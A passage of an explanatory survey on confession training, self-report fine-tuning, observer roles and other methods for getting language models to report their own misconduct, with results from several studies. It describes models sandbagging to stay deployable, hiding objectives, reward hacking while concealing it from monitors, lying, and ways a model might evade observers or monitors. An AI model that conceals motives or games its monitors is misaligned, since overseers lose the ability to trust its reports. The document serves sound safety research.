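$$k > \frac{d - a}{1 - d}$$

In the example, the penalty has to be more than 9 times the ordinary reward. If the judge would notice the tampering only one time in a thousand, it has to be more than 99 times the reward. Such penalties also punish the model heavily when the judge accuses it falsely, so it might confess to things it hasn't done. A safer remedy is to give the judge more computing time than the model has, so that false denials succeed less often. This adds computation to training but not to each later use.

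The model's uncertainty about the judge also encourages honesty. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of honest admissions, 30% of denials of obvious misconduct, and 99% of denials of well-hidden misconduct. If a model commits both kinds equally often but can't tell which is which, it can expect about 65% of its denials to be accepted, so it does best by admitting everything. If it can tell the difference, it will admit the obvious misconduct and deny the rest. Honesty therefore depends partly on the model not knowing what the judge can detect, and more capable models will probably be better at working that out.

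A model can also learn to give false denials without intending to deceive. It may learn to report what a human reviewer would conclude from the visible evidence rather than what it knows. When the reviewer can see everything that matters, both habits produce the same confession and earn the same reward. When something is hidden, a model imitating the reviewer reports nothing wrong, and a judge missing the same evidence accepts the report. Alignment researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge". It is more serious than random errors by the judge because these errors all reinforce the same habit.

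Developers could plant opportunities to cheat, then reward the model for admitting when it took one, even if a judge unaware of the planted opportunity would have missed the cheating. But this works only if the model also learns to admit cheating when the opportunity wasn't planted. A model that recognises the planted cases could learn to be honest only in those.

The model might also recognise that training is over and that its confessions are no longer rewarded. If training has made honest confession something like a reflex, the model may keep confessing anyway, just as a model trained to put an exclamation mark after a certain word would probably keep doing so. A sufficiently capable model could still try to get around this reflex, for example by writing misleading notes during the task for its later confession to draw on. No experiment has yet tested confessions on a model that capable.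 The condition $a > d$ describes only what training rewards, so it can't show whether the model would keep confessing honestly afterwards.

### What confession training changed

Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. A separate judge, given a definition of the bad behaviour in each test, sorted the confessions into five groups. In the best group, the model admitted that the behaviour had broken a specific instruction. In the other four, it mentioned the behaviour only in passing, was unsure whether it had happened, left it out, or denied it.

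When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report that it had broken an instruction and less likely to report that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely reported a violation that hadn't happened.

So the confessions improved, but the model did not necessarily become more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well without special training. When the researchers examined the confessions that failed before training, they found none in which the model had deliberately left something out. If there was no deliberate concealment to begin with, training can't have removed it. They found no deliberate omissions after training either, and OpenAI attributes almost all of the remaining misses to genuine confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed a mistake.

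The model may simply have learned to write more thorough reports. Longer reports contain more sentences that a judge could count as an admission, and on some tests the model also became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done. But the judge in these tests had different instructions from the one used in training, so the model probably didn't just learn to please one judge. Thorough reports help a developer find ordinary shortcuts whatever the explanation, but these results are only weak evidence that a model with something to hide would admit it.

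In one test, fewer of the model's confessions counted as full admissions after training than before. The model had found out that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. Barak and colleagues looked through the failures and found that most were borderline. The model admitted handing in wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

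Whether this is a real decline depends on what the test was meant to detect. The confessions are accurate if the bad behaviour is giving wrong answers, but they omit the most important part, the motive, if it is giving wrong answers in order to be deployed. A model may have too little information about its own motives to report them. The surest way to identify the motive is to rerun the task without the sentence about deployment and see whether the score goes up. That requires a second full run, so it saves nothing compared with an ordinary external check.

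The decline is still worth investigating before developers use confession training widely. The training may make models more willing to admit shortcuts but vaguer about why they took them. Developers would be slow to notice this, because a hidden motive may have no visible effect for a long time, whereas reward hacking spoils useful work and attracts attention.

### Training on admitted mistakes

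GPT-5 Thinking was not lying in its confessions to begin with, so OpenAI's tests could not show whether training can make a lying model honest. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested this on GPT-4.1 in situations where it lied every time.

Self-report fine-tuning uses very simple examples. The researchers collected 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects and made two short conversations from each. The assistant gives a correct answer in one and a false answer in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The 770 conversations contain no agents, no secret goals and no instructions to conceal anything.

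The tests were much harder. GPT-4.1 worked through tasks of 20 to 150 turns while pursuing a hidden objective from its system prompt, which also told it to keep the objective confidential. In one task, it had to book visitors only on American Airlines flights, even at far higher prices. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In two others, it tutored a user while trying to get the user's email address or pass on a suspicious link. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model directly whether it had a hidden objective.

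They measured the answers by the usual F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of admissions that are genuine:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Before fine-tuning, the model denied having a hidden objective every time, so its recall and F1 were both 0. After fine-tuning, F1 averaged 0.98 across the four tasks, and the model falsely reported a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none.

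Getting the model to reveal what the objective was proved harder. Li and colleagues split each objective into three details and questioned the model ten times about each run, counting a detail only if it came up in at least half of the attempts. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. When the researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning, the results stayed the same on three of the four tasks.

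The wording of the questions mattered a good deal. Starting with a multiple-choice question and then moving to open ones worked best, apparently because the model tended to stick to an admission once it had made one. Opening with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials. Questions about harm also worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because overpriced flights are undesirable without being obviously harmful. A developer who writes one fixed question for every task could therefore get a much worse signal than the model can give.

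The high F1 score measures whether the model admits to having received a hidden objective, whether or not it acted on it. The model completed its hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but confessed in almost every run. A confession is therefore more reliable evidence that the model received a bad instruction than that it followed one. The agent was also no safer after the fine-tuning, as it completed the hidden objectives and evaded an outside monitor about as often as before.

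### Which mistakes to train on

Li and colleagues found that most of the method's effect depended on an apparent flaw in the original training, which taught the model to give false answers as well as to admit them. When they trained the model only on the admissions, with the false answers already in the conversation, detection of hidden objectives fell sharply on two tasks, and the model revealed no details of the objectives on any task. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, which made the false answers closer to what the model would write itself, restored part of the effect.

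The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already admitted such mistakes almost always, so training on the admissions alone had little to correct. Training the model to give false answers, without any admissions, cut its accuracy at judging its own answers from 99% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). Teaching it to admit those answers then meant correcting real dishonesty, and that correction carried over to the hidden objectives. A developer who wants an honest report should look for cases where the model actually lies, because thousands of examples of honesty it already shows may have almost no effect.

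The labels also have to match what the model believes. In another experiment, the researchers chose very difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to correctly call that answer false, most of the improvement in honesty disappeared. When they trained it to call the answer true, which was incorrect but matched its apparent belief, much of the improvement came back. This makes sense because a model trained to call its sincere answer false is learning to contradict itself, even when that answer is wrong. Xi and colleagues found something similar for stated confidence, where labels from the model's own activations worked better than labels from the share of correct answers.

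This is a problem for anyone who makes training labels with a verifier. A verifier shows whether an answer is right, but an honest report should reflect whether the model thought it was right. The two agree on easy questions, so Li and colleagues' school-level set was a good choice. On difficult work they can often differ, and a developer would need to estimate the model's beliefs, for example by sampling several answers and keeping only the cases where those answers match the answer key.

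### Side effects and alternatives

Self-report fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it. The rate fell from 72% to 61%. This complicates the main result, because the system prompt in the honesty tests told the model to keep its hidden objective secret. A model less likely to follow the system prompt would therefore look more honest. Li and colleagues think that this contributed to their results but was probably not the main cause, and they recommend tests in which a confession breaks no instruction.

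The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original on three difficult ability tests when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step. Without the prompt, it often gave short answers like those in its training data and did worse.

A developer can avoid both problems by leaving the agent unchanged and questioning a fine-tuned copy about the agent's transcripts. In Li and colleagues' tests, the copy was slightly worse at detecting hidden objectives, clearly worse at recovering their content, and more easily misled by cover stories. It still did far better than the original model, but it costs about as much to run as a monitor of the same size.

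Some models may need no fine-tuning. An ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 revealed all the details of its hidden objectives on every task when the opening words of a confession were written for it. This worked partly because Claude was more forthcoming to begin with, revealing up to 40% of the details without those opening words. The method worked less well when Claude was given a cover story. Claude mentioned the story in at least 97% of the interrogations, and the share of true details fell by 40% to 48% on three of the four tasks.

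The model could read all these objectives in its system prompt. But a model that picked up a bad goal during training may pursue it without being able to describe it. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced one approach to this problem, introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning and also work on models fine-tuned in very different ways.

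### Does a separate channel make a model more honest?

Self-report fine-tuning makes the ordinary assistant more honest. Confessions are more ambitious, because they are meant to give the model a place where it stays honest even when the assistant has a reason to lie. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which compared the two approaches. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the study used 32 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it.

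Simple methods did best. The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that general honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Training on self-reports in an ordinary conversation format raised it to 52%, averaged over five settings unlike the training data. In three of those settings, the models had been explicitly trained to lie. The self-reports were unrelated to the facts the models were lying about, so the gain shows that honesty can carry over from one subject to another.

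The separate channel was less successful. The Anthropic researchers marked off part of the model's output with special tags and never trained the model to say anything false inside them. They also tried giving the tagged text its own style, and training the assistant to lie outside the tags in answer to questions it answered honestly inside them. None of this worked better than training the assistant to be more honest in general and then asking it to write inside the tags. When the assistant had learned to lie about something, it told the same lie in the tagged text.

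This makes it doubtful that a separate reward is enough to keep a confession honest. The approach may still work with more training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning across many kinds of task, and models often write openly in their private reasoning about things they leave out of their answers, so habits in one part of the output don't always carry over to another. It would help to know whether OpenAI's model answers the same questions just as honestly when a user asks them as an ordinary follow-up, because if it does, the special channel adds nothing.

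The Anthropic study also asked models, in a separate exchange, whether their earlier statements were lies. The models distinguished their lies from their honest statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, even after training to lie. That would be a fairly good signal that takes little compute, but the figures may not measure lie detection. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many model organisms trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If training has changed what a model believes, its false statement is an error rather than a lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that earlier results, good and bad, are hard to interpret, and they built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the chain of thought.

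Training a model to detect lies may add little over prompting one. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that fine-tuned lie detectors barely beat prompted models on new kinds of cases, and that larger prompted models often did better. A developer should therefore compare any trained report with the same model's answer to a plain question, which takes no setup.

### Confessions, written reasoning and the questions nobody asks

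OpenAI's researchers see confessions as a complement to reading the chain of thought. Training rewards confessions for honesty, but it shapes the chain of thought only insofar as the reasoning helps the model do the task. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning, which matters more now that models can solve difficult problems without writing any. A confession can also draw on the model's activations from the task. Barak and colleagues have not measured how much this helps, but they propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's transcripts.

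In a preliminary comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession, the chain of thought, or both, using the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes improved its score. Many of these tests measure whether a hint or a bias influenced the model, and a confession about broken instructions doesn't have to mention either. They expect reward hacking to be a fairer test.

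The result points to a limitation of any report with a fixed structure. A model may honestly answer every question and still not mention a problem the form doesn't cover, whereas someone who reads the chain of thought can notice a problem nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's work on lie detectors raises a similar difficulty, because a detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false.

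OpenAI's form reduces the problem by having the model report unstated instructions and difficult judgement calls, which are broad enough categories to cover some issues developers didn't anticipate. Developers could also ask a follow-up question about what the confession left out. But the model has to generate another answer for each extra question, and if it has learned which admissions the judge checks for, it may give the same incomplete answer again.

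Confessions might also reveal information that the model was right to withhold from users. A user could imitate the developer's request for a confession and ask the model to list whatever it withheld, claiming that the list will be hidden from users. Training a model to confess frankly could make this trick more effective. The developer can reduce the risk by training the model to confess only when the request comes in a real system message, and to say that it withheld something without repeating the content.

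## Training a separate observer role in the same model

A confession comes from the assistant, which is also rewarded in training for pleasing users. Anthropic's tagged channel for honest statements repeated the assistant's lies. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes a role more separate from the assistant, an observer that the researchers added to Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The observer refers to the assistant in the third person and is rewarded in training only for being accurate about what the assistant does.

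### Questions before and after the reply

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers that show whether the system, the user or the assistant is speaking. The researchers added one marker for questions to the observer and another for its answers. Software can insert a question at any point and remove the whole exchange before the assistant continues, so the assistant never reads it.

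Developers can insert a question before the assistant replies to get a prediction, such as how the reply will begin, or afterwards to learn about the assistant's conduct, such as whether it lied. They mostly need answers about conduct, but prediction is easier to train because software can sample a few replies and check the prediction against them.

The observer has no memory of writing the reply, but it shares the assistant's weights, so when it reads the conversation it recomputes the same activations the assistant computed while writing. An outside monitor computes different activations from the same text. Any advantage the observer gets from being part of the same model has to come from this difference.

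### What the observer learned from

The supervised training used two datasets of 24,950 examples each. For the first dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5 read five sampled replies to a prompt and wrote questions and answers that had to fit at least four of the replies. The observer learned to give those answers from the prompt alone.

The second dataset taught the observer to explain a reply it could see. Claude Haiku invented 500 traits, mostly personas and speaking styles, and software inserted them one at a time into the assistant's system prompt. In one example, the assistant wrote like a disappointed museum educator who saw every question as a sign of cultural decline. Claude Haiku had access to the trait when it wrote the questions and answers. The observer's training example left out the system prompt, so the observer had to work out what was odd about the reply from the reply itself.

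The observer did best when trained on both datasets. On the oversight tests described below, its mean AUROC was 0.878 with predictions alone, 0.890 with hidden traits alone, and 0.907 with an equal mix. The labels had many errors. In 15.2% of the hidden-trait examples, the answer quoted a passage from a different reply to the same prompt. The researchers left these examples in, so better labels might produce a better observer.

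A reinforcement learning stage then trained the observer to reason before answering. Some questions asked how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. In one case, the assistant had treated an odd message as a greeting in 3 of 10 replies, and the observer had to predict the rate after the researchers deleted a paragraph. They sampled ten new replies to the edited prompt to find the answer. If the behaviour appears in $k$ of the ten, the target $y$ and the reward for stating a probability $q$ are

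$$y = \frac{k + 0.5}{11}, \qquad \text{reward} = 1 - (q-y)^2$$

This is the Brier score again, with a measured rate in place of a single right-or-wrong outcome. The new rate was 2 in 10, so $y$ was about 0.23. Stating 20% would earn 0.999, and stating 90% would earn 0.55. The added half keeps the target away from 0 and 1, because ten samples are too few to establish that the rate is exactly 0 or 1.

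The other questions were multiple choice. The observer had to pick the description that fitted the assistant's reply, and the wrong options described four other models' replies to the same prompt. General knowledge of how chatbots behave is little help, because every option describes something a chatbot did. The researchers sampled four new replies from the assistant and kept a question only if the right option fitted at least three of them.

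### Holding the assistant still

Training one role changes the other, since both use the same weights. Training the observer could make the assistant lose abilities, or change the assistant's behaviour so much that the descriptions the observer learned to give are no longer accurate.

To prevent this, the researchers alternated observer training with on-policy distillation. The current model answers ordinary prompts as the assistant, and training moves its probabilities for each token of those answers towards the original model's. Because the current model writes the answers, the correction applies to the text it now tends to produce.

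The assistant mostly kept its abilities. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell from 66.8% to 64.1% on MMLU-Pro and rose from 77.3% to 82.8% on GPQA Diamond. Its behaviour changed more. When the researchers sampled new replies to 120 training prompts, only 70% of the prediction labels and 34% of the hidden-trait labels still fitted. Some of this would happen without any drift, because a hidden-trait label describes a single reply and the original model would also vary its replies. But the replies also became shorter, with the median falling from 178 to 140 words on the prediction prompts.

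### Results on five oversight tests

The tests concern misbehaviour that often leaves little trace in the text. The sycophancy test uses 1,500 ethical dilemmas to check whether the assistant changed its verdict to match the user's. In the harm-pressure test, the user announces a plan to build a weapon and then asks a chemistry or biology question, and the assistant sometimes gives an answer it would not normally give. A third test covers cheating on coding tasks. WeirdChat covers false claims to be human or to have run code. The value-leakage test checks whether the assistant's numerical estimates would shift if, for example, a high estimate meant a donation to a bad cause.

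In three of the five tests, the researchers checked the labels by sampling the assistant repeatedly. For sycophancy, the assistant had to give a stable verdict when the user expressed no opinion, then switch in at least four of five samples when the user disagreed. Repeating this for every conversation would take far too much computation, so a trained signal could usefully replace this kind of check.

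| Method, applied to the original assistant | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Outside transcript monitor (GLM-5.3) | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant, with no extra training | 0.776 |

The observer gave these answers immediately, without generating any text. Software wrote the opening of the answer and compared the probabilities of the possible verdicts. If the same model serves as both assistant and observer, the software can also reuse the model's earlier computation on the conversation and process only the new question. An observer used this way needs far less compute than an outside monitor, which has to read the whole conversation.

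Having the observer reason before answering took more compute and made its signal less accurate. Before reinforcement learning, the observer's reasoned answers had a mean AUROC of 0.719. Training raised this to 0.823 while the reasoning grew from about 600 to 1,700 tokens, but the outside monitor reached 0.822 when it also reasoned. The researchers suspect that the answer format hurt accuracy more than the reasoning did, because an observer that reasons has to state a percentage, which is coarser than a probability read directly from the model. They could test this by letting the observer reason and then reading the probability of "yes".

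Adding an honesty prompt from Anthropic's earlier study raised honesty training's average to 0.884, and the observer's remaining lead depends on one test, value leakage. The observer scored 0.890 on that test, against 0.767 for honesty training. It was slightly behind on sycophancy and harm pressure, level on WeirdChat, and slightly ahead on reward hacking. Without value leakage, the observer averages 0.912 and honesty training 0.913. Value leakage requires predicting how the assistant would behave under a different prompt, which is close to what the observer practised in training. However, the observer had no special prompt of its own and might have improved with one.

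The comparison between the observer and the assistant reporting on itself has a similar weakness. Only the observer had a short extra round of training on 320 examples in a tagged format, and the tests use tagged answers, so the gap of 0.03 may overstate the benefit of a separate role.

The reward-hacking test has only 40 items, one bad and one good step from each of 20 runs. AUROC compares every bad step with every good one, which makes 400 pairs. The observer scored 0.985 and honesty training with the prompt scored 0.965, a difference of eight pairs. Moving a single bad step from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower AUROC by 0.05.

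Even the larger tests have a much more even mix of lies and honest answers than real use. The researchers found only 73 lies under harm pressure, against 3,983 honest answers, and tested the methods on 73 of each. At the original ratio, the observer, which scored an AUROC of 0.814 on this test, would probably give many more false warnings than true ones. The study also covers only one model, whose replies in these tests included no written reasoning, and it doesn't compare the observer with a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

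### Does the observer have privileged access?

If the observer succeeds because it shares the assistant's weights, a model with different weights should do worse after the same training. To test this, the researchers trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same examples about Qwen. These models reached mean AUROCs of only 0.684 and 0.647, respectively.

The two trained outsiders scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on WeirdChat, not much better than chance. An untrained GLM-5.3 reached 0.995 on the same test by reading the text, which suggests that lack of access is not the main reason they did poorly. The answer format is one possible cause, since Inkling-Small never put as much as 95% of its probability on the permitted answers in part of the value-leakage test. Training may also have made the two models worse, but there are no scores from before training to check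 this.

A separate prediction test gives better evidence of access. Each method saw only a user's message and answered multiple-choice questions about how Qwen would reply. No reply existed yet, so the answer was not in the text. The observer got 63% right, compared with 43% for the outside model trained on the same data and 48% for GLM-5.3. Activation oracles did best, at 71%, which suggests that Qwen's activations contain information about the coming reply that the observer has not learned to use.

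A model may need only familiarity with its own habits to predict itself well. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one case, GPT-5.5 predicted that adding a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem would not change its answer, but it then gave a different answer in 9 of 10 attempts. Reinforcement learning improved such predictions in three families of open models, but models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models could. Qwen3-8B sometimes predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour in one task.

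Other results suggest that models have some privileged access to themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that in all five model families tested, a model's own explanation of an answer helped to predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanation did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model predicts itself better than other models do because it makes the prediction with the same learned concepts that shape its behaviour, which doesn't show that it is aware of its own processing. This interpretation fits most of the evidence. Experiments that insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices might show such awareness. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of these experiments and found the results "fairly messy".

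A developer may not care whether an observer introspects, but the kinds of misconduct it can catch do matter. An observer that relies on knowledge of the assistant's habits should do well on common faults such as sycophancy, but may miss a rare, deliberate act that is out of character. Asking the Qwen observer about another model's transcripts would help show how it detects misconduct. If it did as well on those as on Qwen's, it would be relying on a general skill at reading transcripts.

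### The retrained assistant was easier to monitor

The researchers also repeated the tests on replies the assistant wrote after observer training. The observer did about as well as before, at 0.899, and every other method improved on average. Asking the assistant directly improved most, from 0.776 to 0.892, while activation oracles rose from 0.796 to 0.849 and the outside monitor rose from 0.828 to 0.848.

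The researchers offer three possible explanations. The assistant may now behave in ways that are easier to detect from the text. The observer's skill at reporting may have carried over to the assistant role. Or training may have changed the model's activations so that other tools can decode them more easily.

The outside monitor's small gain counts against the first explanation, since a monitor that reads only text should have benefited most from more obvious misbehaviour. The large gain from direct questions fits the second. The sycophancy test supports the third, because the activation oracle's AUROC rose from 0.638 to 0.829 after observer training but barely changed, to 0.639, after honesty training. The researchers did not test the three explanations separately, so all may be partly right.

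Most methods got better on sycophancy, harm pressure and value leakage but worse on reward hacking and WeirdChat. The test cases also changed, because the researchers had to generate new ones from the new assistant. It lied on 29 questions under harm pressure, and the original had not lied on 14 of them. When the researchers trained the assistant to report on itself, without an observer, the activation oracle's score for spotting false claims to have run code fell from 0.858 to 0.684.

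Asking the retrained model in its assistant role works almost as well as asking it in its observer role. If that holds for other models, the main benefit of observer training may come from the questions and their checked answers, and the separate role may add little.

### Training the reasoning to be informative

Observer training unintentionally made the assistant easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) aimed for this effect by changing the chain of thought. A monitor can use written reasoning only if that reasoning is related to what the model then does, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

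They therefore reward reasoning that helps to predict the output. In the language of information theory, they increase the mutual information between the two, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after reasoning $k$. The reward for output $i$ is

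$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\ln\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of the output. Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning, and a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is $\ln(0.8/0.275)$, or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would reveal nothing about it and the reward would be 0.

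Anwar and colleagues constrain the training in two ways. They cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the reasoning, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code that predicts its outputs perfectly but means nothing to a reader. The method uses no labels of bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

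The first tests used models whose reasoning earlier training had made less useful. One small coding model had learned to cheat on tests while hiding this from a monitor. After the new training, it cheated on 27% of problems instead of 86%, and the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A control model rewarded for longer reasoning produced reasoning of the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of problems to about 17% with the new training. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

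Anwar and colleagues call it replacement when the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour, and revelation when it behaves as before but its reasoning exposes what it is doing. Replacement seems to have played a small part in the retrained Qwen assistant too. It lied on 37 of 4,157 questions asked under harm pressure, compared with 46 for the original.

The method also helped models that had not been deliberately damaged. After training, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model's activations better predicted whether the model would respond safely to HarmBench's harmful requests. The average of the probe's accuracy on safe and unsafe answers rose from 71% to 80%. So training aimed only at the written reasoning also made the activations easier to use, much as observer training had. Anwar and colleagues leave open how well the gains survive further training or a model that tries to evade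 monitoring.

### Split personality training

A developer can also keep the second role out of the assistant's weights. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts an "honest persona" into a LoRA adapter. The assistant answers with the adapter off, so training the persona cannot change the assistant. Software then switches the adapter on and adds a special token and an instruction, and the persona writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL.

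Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews used for training. For each task, the researchers ran the model with a neutral system prompt and with one that encouraged a fault, for example by telling it to be kind about a user's essay. Unlike an ordinary reviewer, Claude saw both prompts and both answers, so it could judge whether the kindness had distorted the feedback.

The main test used a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of its reward model and to deny doing so. For example, it added population figures to answers that mentioned countries. Without the adapter, it never reported this behavior. With the adapter, it flagged 96.6% of the affected answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones, for an overall accuracy of 96%. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, without this training or the adapter, reached 72.2% accuracy.

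That gap is weaker evidence of access than it looks, because the ordinary model lacked the review training as well as the hidden habits. In *Ablating Split Personality Training*, a member of the project's team gave an ordinary Llama the same training, and it did as well as the model with the hidden habits. The adapter had apparently learned to recognise padding and flattery in the text. The model with the hidden habits did show some self-knowledge, since its reviews sometimes cited an invented "Oxford study" from its earlier training that the ordinary model could not have known about, but the verdicts did not depend on it. The ordinary Llama is a better control than the one in the observer study, because it started from the same base model and clearly learned the task.

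The follow-up also dropped most of the original design. A plain question from the user worked at least as well as the split personality, and training with it was two to three times faster. Removing the written review didn't consistently change accuracy, so a verdict of about three tokens was enough. These results come mostly from a benchmark where the bad answers are fairly easy to spot, and the split personality or the review might still help on a harder one.

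Dietz and colleagues also tried leaving the adapter off while the model reread the conversation and switching it on only for the review. The persona then works from exactly the activations the assistant produced, and software can reuse them instead of recomputing them. Accuracy fell to between 85% and 87%. In this experiment, rereading the conversation with the reviewer's weights helped accuracy more than working from the assistant's exact activations.

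The researchers also trained the observer as an adapter, so it can work the same way. They measured its main AUROC of 0.907 on replies from the original assistant, so a developer could keep using that assistant and load the observer only to ask it questions. This avoids the drift, but the observer has to reread each conversation, and the assistant doesn't become easier for other tools to monitor.

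A reviewer with separate weights can still be manipulated, because it reads what the user wrote. An automated attacker that targeted the honest persona directly needed about four attempts on average to get a harmful answer approved. Adding a short remark about jailbreaks to the review instruction stopped 50 further attempts on one model and made no difference on another.

### Objectives that training put there

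Nobody has tested the Qwen observer on a model that picked up a hidden objective during further training, which is where oversight matters most. The nearest evidence comes from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained one adapter on many models with known habits, then applied it to new models.

The adapter can fail badly on models unlike those used to train it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on seven hidden behaviours in versions of Qwen3-14B, such as switching to French after a rare trigger word. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the behaviour. Where it failed, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model did not have. A confident false report may be worse than none because it misdirects the investigation.

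Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained an adapter for each model, using that model's activations on its own fine-tuning data. This method detected all seven behaviours and made about half as many false reports. However, it requires the data that caused the problem and a new adapter for each model. An observer trained mainly on personas and everyday replies may have the same trouble with unfamiliar objectives, so its results on sycophancy don't justify trusting it to detect sabotage.

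### Keeping the reports out of the assistant's training

The researchers who studied the observer role recommend against using its reports to train the assistant, because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer. Suppose a developer cuts the assistant's reward whenever the observer reports a lie. The assistant can avoid the penalty either by lying less or by lying in ways the observer doesn't recognise. Since the two roles share weights, the same training could also make the observer less likely to report lies.

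Training the observer had already changed the assistant, and the researchers think training the assistant could also change the observer. If the assistant's ordinary training made it deceptive, some of that deceptiveness could spread to the observer, even if the observer's reports never affected a reward. They suggest training both roles together from the start, so that the observer learns from the assistant's current behaviour rather than that of an earlier version.

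## What happens when a signal enters the reward

Training can also teach a model to evade its own observer when the signals are flags, confessions or stated confidence. How serious this risk is depends on whether training rewards the signal for being accurate or punishes the behaviour that the signal reports.

### Rewarding accuracy and punishing what the signal reports

Suppose a model states a probability $q$ that it cheated on a task, and the true probability, given all the information its computation reflects, is $p$. If the developer can find out afterwards whether the model cheated ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$), training can subtract $a(q-y)^2$ from the reward, where $a$ sets the weight on accuracy. This is the Brier score again, so the expected penalty is smallest when the model states $q = p$. OpenAI follows the same principle with confessions, which a judge scores for honesty alone.

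Training could instead subtract $\lambda q$ from the reward, to discourage cheating by penalizing the model for admitting it. This penalty depends only on the model's statement, so stating $q = 0$ earns the most reward whether or not the model cheated. Honest work also avoids the penalty when the model states $q = 0$, so if cheating earned more reward than honest work before the penalty was added, cheating without admitting it still does.

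Using both terms distorts the signal by a predictable amount. Leaving out a part that doesn't depend on $q$, the average reward from the signal is

$$-a(q-p)^2 - \lambda q$$

The expected reward is highest when the model states the probability $q = p - \lambda/(2a)$, or 0 if that is negative, where $p$ is the probability it actually assigns to having cheated. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a model that is 90% sure it cheated does best by stating 65%, and one that is 20% sure does best by stating 0%. Once $\lambda$ reaches $2a$, the model does best by stating 0% even when it is certain it cheated.

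A simple way to avoid this is to subtract $\lambda y$ instead of $\lambda q$, since the developer already has to find out $y$ for the accuracy term. The model is then penalized for cheating whether or not it reports it, so its best report is $p$ again. But this works only on tasks where the developer can find out what happened. Punishing the report is most tempting on the other tasks, because there the report is the developer's only evidence.

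### How pressure on one output reaches another

Separate rewards do not fully protect a signal, because the signal and the answer come from the same weights. Reinforcement learning makes an output $u$ more or less likely by moving many weights slightly. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of its log probability, which lists how much that log probability would change with each weight. A training step on $u$ then changes the log probability of a different output $v$ by roughly

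$$\Delta \log \pi(v) \approx \eta\, A\,(g_u \cdot g_v)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is the advantage, meaning how far the reward for $u$ was above or below average. The change is zero only if the two gradients have nothing in common. An answer and a report on that answer share a context and probably many internal features, so training on one will usually move the other. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* found this coupling in one direction, since training the observer changed the assistant.

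The pressure is more direct when the report is part of the answer. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied small models that had to combine four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned the models to admit failed attempts, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions and did not penalize admissions.

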